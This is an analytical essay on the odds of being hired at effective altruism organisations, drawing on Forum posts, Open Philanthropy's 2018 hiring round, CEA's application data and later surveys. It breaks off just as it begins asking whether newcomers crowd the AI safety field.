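# How hard it is to get hired in effective altruism, and whether newcomers crowd the AI safety field

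## The call for talent and the 2019 post about twenty failed applications

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Its members donate to or work on global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some members think the long-term future matters most, a view called longtermism, and they tend to rank AI safety among their top priorities.

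An EA organisation is an employer that identifies with the movement or gets its money and staff mainly from within it. There have never been many. In early 2019, people on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, wrote of "the usual ~20 EA orgs" and put their combined staff at several hundred. The most relevant here are Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving; the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024; and 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

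For several years, people at effective altruism organisations said publicly that they were short of good staff. Some very strong applicants believed them and applied, but weren't hired. Forum users have argued ever since about how both things could be true and how low the odds of being hired are.

### The 2015 case for talent over money

An organisation or a cause is talent-constrained when a lack of suitable people holds it back more than a lack of money does, and funding-constrained when the reverse holds. The best-known argument that causes are talent-constrained is 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, from November 2015. Under its proposed test, a cause is short of some type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than adding a donation equal to the worker's salary. The way to find out is to ask the leaders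 of a field how much money they would trade for a good hire. 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research, and the lowest answer was around £100,000 a year, while two ran into the millions. The question was about an "especially good researcher", though, so the answers don't measure what the next competent applicant is worth.

AI safety was one of the main examples. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research in the area, Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million to fund the remaining good proposals, and 80,000 Hours knew of other wealthy donors who wanted to pay for researchers but thought too few were worth paying. Higher salaries would not fix this quickly, because the skills took years to build and few people were interested. A footnote gives a more general reason. Donors who cannot easily judge the quality of research need researchers who share their goal, and there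 may be few of those at any price.

80,000 Hours also expected the imbalance to get worse. It estimated that donations from people earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income) would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, and Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. The number of people able to do the work was not about to grow at a similar rate. 80,000 Hours therefore argued that too many members were aiming to earn to give, and that more of them should do "direct work", meaning research, policy, advocacy or founding something.

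The argument had qualifications that people often left out when they repeated it. Ending factory farming was an exception, because more people were eager to work on it than there were paid jobs. Someone who could earn a very high salary might still do best by donating. 80,000 Hours also conceded that only the few people with the right skills can fill a given talent gap, whereas anyone's money can help fill a funding gap. Much of the direct work it recommended was outside EA organisations, in economics PhDs, think tanks, the civil service and start-ups serving the global poor. But it also reported that EA organisations wanted operations staff, managers and generalist researchers "with an effective altruist mindset", which a keen graduate could reasonably read as an invitation to apply.

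### Twenty applications, no offer

On 26 February 2019, a pseudonymous user who had answered the call for talent posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (EA applicant, 2019), which reported 20 applications in 12 months and no offer. Seventeen applications were unsuccessful. The applicant withdrew the other three, one because of visa problems and two by declining a final-stage test or trial.

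The post lists the hours spent on each application, counting travel time at half weight. They add up to about 298, or 15 per application, which fits the author's estimate of 7–8 weeks of full-time work. The author guessed that looking for vacancies and deciding which to try roughly doubled the total. Much of the time went on work tests (sample tasks set during an application) and work trials (longer periods of working with the employer before any offer).

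The applications varied a lot in how long they took and how far they got. Applying to be chief of staff to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, took 32 hours and ended after a two-day trial. The application for Open Philanthropy's research analyst role took 22 hours and ended at a work test. Applying to FHI's Research Scholars Programme took 50 hours and involved two work tests. An application for a project manager post at a Cambridge research centre took two hours and ended at the first stage.

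EA applicant had ranked 16th among around 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. They also knew several other people in the top 5% of demanding courses, with serious extracurricular records, who had each applied for at least five EA positions and failed every time. All 20 roles EA applicant applied for were in longtermist work, movement building, or support functions such as grant-making. None were in global health or animal welfare, and EA applicant warned that those fields might be different.

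The author mostly wanted information. Had they known how competitive the jobs were, they would have chosen applications more carefully, explored other careers sooner, and felt less like "a total loser" after each refusal. In the comments, they said employers should state how many people applied last time, how many personalised invitations they are sending out, and how long the process will take at worst.

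The post is weak evidence about the odds because it covers one person's year, and people whose first application succeeds rarely write about it. The author agreed with a commenter that 20 applications was unusual. The count of 17 failures also slightly overstates the post's case, since one was a grant application and two were unsolicited approaches, one to an employer that decided to hire nobody and one to an employer that never replied. That leaves 14 ordinary job applications, and the applicant seems to have reached the last stage in five of them. If, for illustration, each last stage had three equally good candidates, someone would be rejected in all five about 13% of the time, without any flaw in the applicant or error by an employer. On those assumptions, a year like this one is unlucky but not extraordinary, and if a few hundred people are trying, dozens will have a similar one.

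The post is much better evidence for narrower claims. It shows that excellent grades, publications and commitment were not enough to get a job, and it shows the toll the search took. It also shows that somebody who had attended several EA conferences, talked to dozens of people and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice could still believe that the jobs would be easy to get. I'd guess that this mistaken belief caused most of the harm.

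Asked in the comments under *After one year of applying for EA jobs* why anyone would apply so often, the author gave several reasons. The author had believed that EA organisations "were really talent-starved and needed me". Friends reinforced this belief, and more than one seriously suggested applying to be Open Philanthropy's chief operating officer, a post that went to the person who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Vacancies at EA organisations also arrived by email, sometimes with a personal invitation that the author mistook for a sign of good odds. 80,000 Hours never sent a vacancy in biosecurity, the author's other serious option, and looking for one alone seemed daunting. Status mattered too. A job at a major EA organisation would have felt like having made it, while a master's degree in machine learning felt like years of preparation for work that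 might never come. The author did not think most of these jobs were clearly better than the alternatives, but they were closer to hand and supposedly easy to get.

### The replies

The post drew 184 comments and 407 points, the most of any Forum post that month. Forum users still link to it and still make the same complaint. *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?*, from September 2025, describes a career path on which "you just get rejected over and over".

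Some of the most useful replies came from people who had logged their own applications. Max Daniel had spent about 101 hours on seven applications in 2018 and won a place on the same FHI programme that had turned EA applicant away. Aaron Gertler had tried for roughly ten roles, spending about 70 hours plus a paid 60-hour trial at CEA, which hired him. Both men spent 13 to 15 hours per application, almost exactly what EA applicant had spent. Daniel had already worked at another EA organisation and Open Philanthropy had referred Gertler to CEA, but two cases are too few to establish that these connections made the difference. In a third reply, an anonymous graduate of a leading university reported more than 20 failed applications in seven months, along with worsening depression and anxiety.

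A missing time limit also explains some of the hours in the logs. In its instructions for one work test, Open Philanthropy told applicants that people had historically taken two to eight hours, but it set no limit. EA applicant took 16 hours, and three acquaintances took 8, 16 and 24. Applicants knew the competition was fierce, so without a limit they had a reason to keep polishing. Luke Muehlhauser, who had managed Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, called the omission an oversight and said he had added a limit to the draft instructions.

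Another commenter objected that long searches are normal elsewhere. People with science PhDs often spend months looking for work in industry, and some apply for more than 50 professorships, which easily takes 100 hours. Gertler added that a hedge fund had once put him through an unpaid hiring process as long as Open Philanthropy's. Others remembered getting jobs in teaching or software after four to eight hours of tests and interviews. The comparison with academia seems fair on total effort, but the academic figures come to perhaps two hours per application, against 15 for EA applicant. People seeking professorships also mostly know that the search will be long and hard, while EA applicant had heard the opposite.

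Daniel pointed out that he had started his search with more than $10,000 in savings and parents he could move back in with, and he thought the movement was losing people who had neither. Some would never apply, though one of them might have been the best candidate, and others might conclude that the movement had no place for them. A commenter from an ordinary background said that an employer can propose a two-week trial without realising that the candidate must quit a job to do it. Muehlhauser said this was one reason Open Philanthropy paid for its remote work tests. But only 4 of EA applicant's 20 applications brought any payment, and a small charity short of money may struggle to pay every candidate.

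Peter Wildeford, who helped run the research group Rethink Priorities, used *After one year of applying for EA jobs* to defend earning to give. He argued that far more people can do it than can get one of these jobs, that many EA organisations still needed money, and that too few donors controlled the available money. He had "never seen a community so excited to turn away money". Gertler, by contrast, said that people he met admired donors. Others argued about whether money was short. One commenter could name five or even ten young charities that would turn donations into jobs at once. Another answered that these charities might have failed to raise funds only because donors expected little from them. Neither had figures. Still, the exchange exposes a weakness in the 2015 message as many people understood it. If donating is second-best and the jobs are nearly impossible to get, most of the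 audience has nothing to do that feels worthwhile.

Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours replied, speaking for himself, not the whole team. He accepted that the phrase "talent gaps" had confused people, said this was partly his organisation's fault, and pointed to a clarification from the previous November. He wrote that most of the organisation's priority problems lacked very specific sets of skills, not talent in general. That would explain why a good doctor was rejected for a job that needed other skills. It fits less well with the feedback EA applicant usually got after reaching a last stage, which was that the application had cleared the hiring bar but someone else's was better.

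## Why an employer can be short of staff and still reject strong applicants

Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts is the best-documented case of an employer rejecting people it admired. It was also one of the searches that rejected the applicant who wrote the 2019 post. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser 2019) describes the search stage by stage.

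### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

The round opened in February 2018 with advertisements on the 80,000 Hours podcast and social media, emails to university departments, and personal messages to promising people. Applicants faced a résumé screen, three work tests done remotely, an interview, and a three-month trial in person. In a March 2018 question-and-answer session, *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky told prospective applicants that the tests would usually count for more than the résumé.

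More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's aims. Muehlhauser singles out the 58 who did best on the tests. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, 12 started it in September, and four of them got jobs. A fifth person did so well on the tests that Open Philanthropy hired them without a trial. Muehlhauser doesn't state how many people applied in total.

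The trial was expensive. Trialists got a salary, health insurance and help with housing, and anyone who wasn't offered a job got three months' severance. Nearly all of them evaluated the likely impact of the farm animal welfare programme, and each did at least one more project suited to their likely specialism. Even so, staff usually needed about two months to tell who was right for the job, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could cut this to much less than four to six weeks.

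He concluded that the applicant pool was strong but that Open Philanthropy's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak. Assessment was hard because much of the work was new. For example, the organisation wanted analysts to judge how its past grants had performed, but it had no finished examples of this work. Some of its work tests came from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had refined them over years. These tests seemed fair and reliable but not much like the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a possible grant was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas.

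Open Philanthropy also found it hard to put new analysts to work, because they needed guides and training materials that it had barely begun to write and might take years to finish. Until then, it could use only people who would do well without them. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people he had turned away could excel there later.

This is the employer's own account, and nobody checked how the rejected applicants would have done. Still, an employer has little reason to invent a weakness of its own, and the details are consistent. Open Philanthropy had the money to hire thirty people and train them, but it had run short of supervision capacity, meaning the number of junior people that experienced staff can train and direct well. Even 12 trialists at once had proved too many. They found the programme more stressful than staff had realised and were unsure how Open Philanthropy would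 judge them. Muehlhauser did not expect to repeat it at that scale soon.

### Specific skills

In his reply to the 2019 applicant, Lempel blamed a shortage of specific skills. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which he pointed to, describes those skills. AI safety, for instance, needed machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood the long-term risks. It also needed people who could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, and people with enough policy experience to take influential government jobs. Narrower profiles are harder to fill, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help.

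80,000 Hours estimated that a typical hiring process accepts 1–10% of applicants. If an employer were so keen to hire that it tripled that rate, it would still reject 70–97% of applicants.

Being "talent-constrained" is a matter of degree. Shortages also differ between causes (global health was much shorter of money than work on global catastrophes) and can change within a couple of years. An organisation can lack both money and skills, or neither. Several employers surveyed in 2018 reported neither shortage, and 80,000 Hours suggested they might instead lack managers or a clear plan.

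80,000 Hours also said that it and other organisations sometimes called an organisation talent-constrained if people who could get a job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. An employer with no vacancies can meet that definition, though most job-seekers would not read the phrase that way. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, a Forum post, proposed a plainer definition, under which an employer is talent-constrained if it can't readily hire the people it needs despite offering competitive pay.

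Some data support the skills explanation. In a comment under *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (Ball, 2025), a recruiter for animal charities reported on 3,000 jobs that her organisation had advertised from 2021 to 2024. Employers re-advertised 18% of about 380 high-impact roles, against 2.5% of the rest, which suggests that searches for the high-impact roles failed more often. But the comparison is partly circular, because a role counted as high-impact only if it needed a scarce skill.

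A shortage of specific skills probably explains why senior and specialist posts stay empty, but it doesn't explain why strong graduates are rejected for junior ones. When Open Philanthropy was hiring analysts, it reported more people with the right background than it could assess. 80,000 Hours had noticed something similar. Its last correction mentions positions that had recently drawn so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the top ones apart.

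### Vetting and networks

In *EA is vetting-constrained*, EA person (2019) shifted the argument from jobs to grants. The post argued that the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people, but not enough vetting, the work of judging whether a person or project is good enough to hire or fund. EA person guessed that 10 to 20 young organisations would happily use the money to employ these people. One start-up had approached at least four grant-makers. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays. Another start-up learned that its grant-maker relied on references because it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project. With more vetting, EA person argued, more organisations would get money and the surplus applicants would find work in them.

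Several grantmakers replied, and they didn't all agree. Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for movement-building projects, had received fewer applications than she expected and had time to vet more. She funded about a quarter of the applications she received, and about half were clearly below her bar. A year later she was still getting only about 12 per round. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy called the diagnosis "somewhat directionally correct". She thought the easy grants were gone and that each new one took more effort to check, advise or reshape. Jan Kulveit of FHI said the scarcest thing was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement, whom grantmakers had to consult. Someone objected that venture capitalists manage without being leading experts in what they fund.

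Another commenter under the same post pointed out that the amount of vetting needed depends on the bar, from none if the bar is very low to more than anyone could do if it is high enough. So anyone who says vetting is the limiting factor is taking the current bar for granted. Zabel thought lowering it would be bad for the world but said she couldn't easily explain why. EA person thought it was already too high. Neither offered evidence, and their disagreement seems to me more important than the one about how busy grantmakers were.

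When vetting is slow, people rely on personal connections. Muehlhauser reported that 90% of the 58 best performers in Open Philanthropy's hiring round had come across the advertisement through several sources in the organisation's existing networks, and none had come from cold outreach. He also estimated that 26% of the 58 might not have applied without personal encouragement from Open Philanthropy. That share rose to 7 of the 17 people invited to the trial and 3 of the 5 hires.

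The figures don't establish that insiders had an advantage, because Muehlhauser gives no matching figures for the whole pool. If 90% of all applicants had come through the same networks, the 90% among the best would not be evidence of an advantage. Staff also graded the tests blind, though the new test may have rewarded familiarity with the movement's ideas, which people mostly pick up from its members. Five hires are also too few to support a trend.

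Ball thought that employers should use their networks more instead of spending time and money on an open round when they already know competent people who are looking for work. A hiring manager answered that networks also reflect bias towards "people like us", and that an open round gives outsiders a chance. The recruiter for animal charities added that a bad hire can cost three to five times as much as a hiring round. If so, skipping the round saves money on average as long as it raises the chance of a bad hire by less than 20 to 33 percentage points. Nobody in the thread knew how much skipping a round raises that chance.

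### Pay

Since at least 2014, people have asked why an employer wouldn't offer more salary if a good hire is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to it. This is the standard question in labour economics, where a lasting shortage usually suggests that pay is too low. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* applied this reasoning to EA organisations and concluded that those short of talent should consider paying more.

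80,000 Hours partly agreed, but listed reasons why raising pay helps less than one might expect. Many candidates care more about the mission than the salary, so a large rise may attract few extra people, and some of those may come for the wrong reasons. Higher pay also doesn't reduce the cost of searching and training. And it is expensive if, for fairness, existing staff get the same rise. Suppose ten people earn the same salary and the employer must offer 10% more to attract an eleventh. If everyone gets the rise, hiring that person costs 1.1 of the old salaries plus ten rises of 0.1, or 2.1 in total.

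Employers claimed that their staff were worth far more than that. 80,000 Hours' *why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives the survey question behind those claims: how much compensation would an employer need if a typical recent hire had to stop working, for it or anyone else, for three years? The average answer for a junior hire was over $1 million. At a salary of $70,000, 2.1 salaries for three years come to about $440,000, so the rise would still look worth the cost.

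The most likely explanation is that the million-dollar figure applies to someone the employer has already found, trained and come to trust, not to the next hire. 80,000 Hours also listed applying it to new hires as a misconception, because a hiring round brings costs, delays and risks that keeping an existing employee avoids.

Low pay can't explain why Open Philanthropy rejected strong applicants in 2018. It had over a hundred of them at the salary it offered, already more than it could handle, and higher pay would have attracted more. Pay may matter more for senior people with good jobs elsewhere.

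### Why the search takes so long

Long searches make sense if the best candidate is much better than the next. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* tried to measure this difference by asking leaders how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first in a typical hiring round. The median answer was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. A few very high answers raised the averages to $88,737 and $455,278.

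The survey had a small sample of 25 people at an invitation-only meeting of movement leaders, and Rethink Priorities doesn't say how many of them answered this question. Probably 19 answered for junior posts and 18 for senior ones, since those numbers turn the averages into round totals. The seven respondents Ball cited when she dismissed the survey belonged to a separate, shorter survey of other organisations. Her wider doubt is still reasonable, because respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey and two of them wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed.

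Taken at face value, the figures justify a fair amount of searching. Ball suggested that a full round costs an extra $20,000, which is less than half the median gap for a junior post. The figures may also explain why employers sometimes hire nobody. The median value of a junior second choice, compared with leaving the post empty, was $95,000, and Rethink Priorities noted that a hire may cost about that much. If these estimates are right, a good runner-up may still not be worth employing.

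One commenter on Ball's post doubted that they were. The average gap between the first and second choice was about a third of the value of filling the job. An employer who believed that should be about as happy with a first choice working two-thirds of the time as with a second choice working full-time for the same pay, which is hard to believe of most jobs. Leaders also know what their first choices went on to achieve, but can only guess what the runners-up would have achieved.

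The same commenter argued that hiring tests can't reliably find the best candidate. The SAT, the American university entrance exam, has many questions and has been refined for decades. Yet on a section scored from 200 to 800, the standard error of the difference between two scores was about 40 to 45 points as of 2010, enough to change the order of the top scorers in any large group. A hiring round has fewer questions and is marked subjectively. If repeating it five times would produce three or four different winners, the winner of any one run is unlikely to be much better than the runner-up.

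Testing is still useful, though the objection is strong. Suppose that 100 people apply, that their ability follows a bell curve, and that test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability. On average, the top scorer will be 1.25 standard deviations better than the typical applicant, but only about 0.18 better than the second-highest scorer. An employer would then gain a lot by testing and very little by deliberating over the final two candidates. A long final stage is worthwhile only if it reveals much more than the tests did, as Open Philanthropy's trial apparently did after two months.

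### From spare money to too few grantmakers

The balance between money and people has shifted more than once. In 2015, 80,000 Hours predicted that money would outgrow the supply of suitable people, and its co-founder Benjamin Todd reported in a July 2021 update on the movement's funding and people that it had. In a 2021 follow-up to the post *EA is vetting-constrained*, its author said the problem was worse than in 2019, with "even more money that isn't being spent".

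Then in November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and his giving stopped. Many projects were short of money again, and a reader of Ball's post in 2025 attributed the lack of jobs simply to a lack of funding.

By 2026 the shortage in AI safety had shifted back from money to people. Muehlhauser, by then hiring grantmakers for Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 13 May 2026) that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into the field over the next several years. He said most of that money was held up because very few people could vet projects. A new grantmaker, by his estimate, would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and if he hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another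 year.

The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced, and named five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and MATS, which trains researchers. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes including Alexander, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

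Lukeprog gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have room for money. It might want funders besides Coefficient Giving, have good uses for more money that still fall short of the bar, or be waiting for staff to review it. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five organisations, mostly within the past year. Of Lukeprog's reasons, only the wait for review reflects a shortage of grantmakers. When an organisation falls below the bar, the standard prevents the funding, and extra staff would help only by finding or creating something better to fund.

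Lukeprog expected new staff to spend much of their time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the case for hiring depended on whether this approach succeeds, and he had not seen evidence to justify confidence in it. Lukeprog reported "strong success" but gave no figures.

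Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because of "insufficient applications", but according to a rejection email that a commenter later posted, more than 1,500 people had applied. Both statements can be true if few of the applicants met its hiring standard, though someone reading the appeal for more applications could hardly have guessed that. Alexander said he no longer urged suitable friends to respond to such appeals.

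Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient Giving didn't offer an unfilled job to the runner-up, a question the 2018 round had also raised. In reply, lukeprog said that it sometimes did, but that it kept a high bar, partly because managers' time was scarce. He had said elsewhere in the thread that recent graduates often do well as grantmakers, but that he could take on only so many before he needed more experienced people to manage them. Rahman suggested hiring more managers.

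## What the figures say about the odds

The most detailed public figures on hiring at an EA organisation come from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which analysed 12 vacancies it recruited for between January 2021 and April 2022.

### One employer's offer rate

Seven of the vacancies were "core" roles, meaning jobs that CEA was actively trying to fill, such as product manager and community events manager. They drew an average of 53.7 applications each. CEA made seven offers (two for one role, none for another and one for each of the rest), so 1.9% of applications led to an offer. Everyone who got an offer accepted it.

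The other five vacancies were "expressions of interest", which let people register for a job that CEA might fill later. They drew almost as many applications and led to no hires. Including them would cut the rate to 1.1%, but they worked more like a waiting list. For example, when CEA opened a full round for a product manager, it contacted the people who had registered and moved those still interested into the round.

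CEA first published a figure of 2.4%. An anonymous commenter couldn't reproduce it because CEA had left out the core role it failed to fill. The two percentages imply that this role alone drew 80 to 90 applications. CEA agreed that the lower figure was more useful. The higher one gives the odds only if the employer finds someone it wants, which an applicant can't know in advance.

The same commenter also disputed CEA's comparison with other employers. CEA had made one hire from 52 applications for a product manager role, and it compared this with a benchmark from Ashby, which makes software for managing job applications. The technology companies in the benchmark hired 4% of applicants, so CEA concluded that it might be slightly more selective. The commenter pointed out that these companies had made offers to 8–9% of applicants, and that about half of the people offered jobs declined. An applicant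 was therefore more than four times as likely to get an offer from them as from CEA.

A CEA staff member replied that the number of applicants depends heavily on how widely an employer advertises. CEA advertised its next product manager round on some job boards outside the movement and received 113 applications, up from 52 in the first round, though its hiring standard hadn't changed. None of the finalists in the first round had ever held the title of product manager, which made it hard to believe that CEA was choosier than a technology company.

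The commenter was right about the odds, but as CEA said, the odds don't show how good a successful applicant has to be. The 4% benchmark was a strange basis for their argument, though. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, gives Ashby's average for all jobs in early 2021 as 121 applications per hire, or 0.8%, less than half of CEA's rate. CEA's table labels the first step of the benchmark "Screen", so the 4% may count only people whom a recruiter had already screened. If so, the comparable figure for CEA is one hire from 28 people screened, or 3.6%, which is nearly the same as the benchmark, though the gap in offers would remain.

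### Hundreds of applicants per job

CEA's data come from before the FTX collapse and before applicants could easily have AI write their applications. In July 2025, Siobhan Ball reported far more applicants per role in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*. She had applied for about 25 roles since January. Most had drawn 300 to 400 applicants, and one, at Open Philanthropy, more than 1,200. At one offer per 350 applications, 25 applications would give about a 7% chance of an offer.

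Bella replied that five hiring rounds Bella had run at 80,000 Hours drew 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants, and thought a recent round for advisers might have drawn around 500. Bella also doubted that several hundred applicants could be typical of every job worth applying for. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 jobs, and perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves effective altruists. For each job to get 300 applicants from within the movement, each of those people would have to apply for 21 to 43 jobs. Ball answered that she was counting all applicants, not just effective altruists. Her range may also be skewed, because employers often didn't reply when she asked for numbers.

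Many applications are not serious competition. Another commenter was certain that at least 800 of the 1,200 had been careless or automated, though he gave no data. That would still leave up to 400 rivals for one job, which is a lot. The share of poor applications can be far higher in the technology industry. Orosz (2026), in *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, quotes a chief executive who gets about 1,000 applications a day, of which "maybe two" are relevant. But he also quotes a head of engineering in Seattle who received 800 résumés for one job and thought they were good.

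A job can attract many applicants and still go unfilled. The figures on re-advertised jobs at animal charities suggest this, and the core role that CEA failed to fill had more applicants than average.

These applicant numbers are ordinary by the standards of 2026, though. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports an average of about 254 applicants per advertisement on Greenhouse, another applicant-tracking platform. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026), which covers 9,473 companies in the United States from January to August, reports 194 applications per hire, rising to 474 at the smallest companies. A third of openings closed with nobody hired. Ashby's average had reached 291 applications per hire by early 2026. These averages depend heavily on which employers use each platform. ICIMS, a third recruiting-software company, reported only 31 applicants per open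 role.

80,000 Hours' usual rounds were less crowded than the average advertisement on Greenhouse, and Ball's were somewhat more crowded. An EA job can still be harder to get than an ordinary one, because someone set on an EA organisation may run out of vacancies, while a rejected accountant can apply to thousands of other employers.

### The odds over a whole search

Most people apply more than once, so the chance of getting at least one offer matters more to them than the odds for any single job. If someone made 20 independent applications, each with odds equal to CEA's rate of one offer per 53.7 applications, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − 1/53.7)^20, or about 69%, and the chance of at least one offer is about 31%. It would take 37 applications to reach an even chance.

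Real applicants don't all have the same odds, which makes the average search less likely to succeed. Suppose that half of them have twice the average chance with each application and the other half have none. The offer rate is still 1.9%, but only 27% of people now get an offer within 20 applications. After 20 rejections, someone who began with no idea which half they were in should think it about 68% likely that they have no chance. The real split can't be that stark, but a long run of rejections is some reason to try a different kind of job, even though luck alone could explain it.

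Individual applicants report both repeated rejection and eventual success. Stijn, who had three PhDs and had co-founded EA Belgium, reported in a comment on Ball's post applying for almost 50 positions at 30 organisations in two years without success. At CEA's rate, 39% of people who applied that often would get nothing. Writing under a pseudonym, Ávila reported 18 rejections in *On failing to get EA jobs*, 12 of them in EA, mostly for early-career work in AI safety. An update in June 2024 added about nine more rejections and three acceptances. A commenter on that post made almost 30 applications after a master's degree before getting an offer from Founders Pledge, which advises donors. He liked the job and suggested that applicants try less prestigious employers first.

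### What the search costs

CEA estimated that people who reached at least the first stage for a core role spent 1.9 hours on the process, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 4.6. The applicant in the 2019 post spent about 15 hours per application. The two figures are compatible because CEA didn't count the time spent writing the application, and most of its candidates dropped out early. CEA estimated that a work trial alone took about 20 hours.

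Some employers ask applicants to do much of the work at the start. *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) describes how the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) chose people for a selective summer fellowship in which newcomers do research under a mentor. ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on its form, but the 17 successful applicants who answered a survey spent 6.8 hours on average, and one spent 20. ERA called the two-hour limit unrealistic and its own mistake. It didn't survey rejected applicants, so their hours are unknown.

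The order of the stages matters because most people fail at the first one. A commenter on Ball's post suggested deciding whether to apply by multiplying the chance of an offer by its value to the applicant, then comparing the result with the cost of the first stage. With a 1% chance of an offer worth $20,000, applying is worth $200. If the applicant's time is worth $20 an hour, that easily justifies a one-hour first stage. It wouldn't justify 40 hours of work, which would cost $800, but applicants who reach the longer stages have much better odds by then. Ávila recommended that employers start with short applications and ask for more time at each later stage, which is how CEA had designed its process.

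Work tests can still deter applicants when they are paid. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, a professional with 15 years' experience who had already done about four work tests said they lost much of their motivation to apply for an exciting job when they learned it required a seven-hour paid test.

The best evidence on morale is *Thank You For Your Time* (Michaels, 2024), a survey of 91 people looking for high-impact jobs in August and September 2023. Of the 84 who described how they felt about the search, 75 (89%) mentioned negative feelings such as stress, frustration or hopelessness, and five mentioned positive ones. Michaels also interviewed 19 people, who had been searching for four months on average and for as long as three years. Several were running out of savings. One had no reliable computer or internet connection and could apply only at work, on the employer's equipment.

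Many interviewees said the biggest barrier was the lack of useful feedback, even after they had spent hours on a work test. Employers who did give feedback mostly praised applicants, who then couldn't tell whether the same weakness was holding them back each time. Some saw employers re-advertise jobs that had drawn hundreds of applicants and began to doubt that the jobs were real.

The survey probably overstates how bad the average search is, because Michaels found respondents through online groups for EA members and career changers, where people who had found work quickly had less reason to answer. But the four-month figure may understate how long a search takes, since it covers only the time up to the interview. *Thank You For Your Time* also has no comparison group of people looking for ordinary jobs, who are often unhappy too. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one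 isn't* (2026) cites Greenhouse data in which 46% of candidates said their faith in the hiring process had decreased. One software engineer in Amsterdam told Orosz they had sent a handcrafted résumé to 30 to 40 positions and heard back from none.

The complaint more particular to EA is that people feel misled. Ball wrote that others in her position had privately told her they were fed up but kept quiet for fear of hurting their chances. She worried that they would come to see the movement as something they had dabbled in as students. She expected to look elsewhere if she wasn't hired soon, and Stijn was thinking of teaching high school.

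### How many people find a job

The share of people who find a job can be much higher than the odds at each job, because people can apply for several. Suppose that 100 people each apply for the same 20 jobs. Each job has 100 applicants, so the odds at each are 1%, but up to 20 of the 100 people (20%) are hired. If the same 2,000 applications had come from 2,000 different people, the odds at each job would still be 1%, but only 1% of the people would find work.

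A commenter on CEA's data gave a similar but gloomier example. If 50 people with some skill all apply for the only five EA jobs that need it, the acceptance rate for each job is 2%, and 10% of the people are hired. The other 90% have no EA job left to apply for, whereas in the wider economy the same 50 people might find 50 jobs.

The two illustrations show why the most important missing number is the count of distinct applicants. CEA counted people once for each of its roles they applied for. Ball and Bella gave numbers for separate rounds, so we can't tell how many people entered more than one. Application counts can also rise without any new applicants. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) compares today's job seekers with those before the pandemic.

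ERA is rare in reporting both applications and applicants. Its 2023 round drew 631 applications from 556 people, because some applied in more than one subject area. It accepted 31 people, which is 4.9% of applications or 5.6% of applicants. The difference is small because the count covers a single programme. Nobody checked how many of the 556 also applied to other employers, and that overlap could be much larger.

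Other gaps make it hard to say who gets hired. CEA's analysis covers 12 of the 34 roles in its system and doesn't separate people CEA rejected from the few who withdrew. It also leaves out applicants who ended up in a different job at CEA or got a referral to another organisation. None of the figures compare the odds for applicants with and without relevant experience, though that comparison would help a newcomer more than any average.

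One commenter on CEA's data suggested using the movement's regular survey to ask how many members want an EA job and don't have one. Another proposed tracking openings, hires, quits and layoffs, as the US government does for the whole economy, but thought it was probably not worth the effort.

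## Whether newcomers crowd the AI safety field

A newcomer with poor odds might also wonder whether applying does harm. AI safety is a small field, and its experienced people already have more work than they can do. The worry covers four separate harms. Newcomers may use up experienced people's time with supervision, or staff time with applications. They may take places that someone almost as good would have filled. And those who fail lose time and may turn against the field.

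### Supervision

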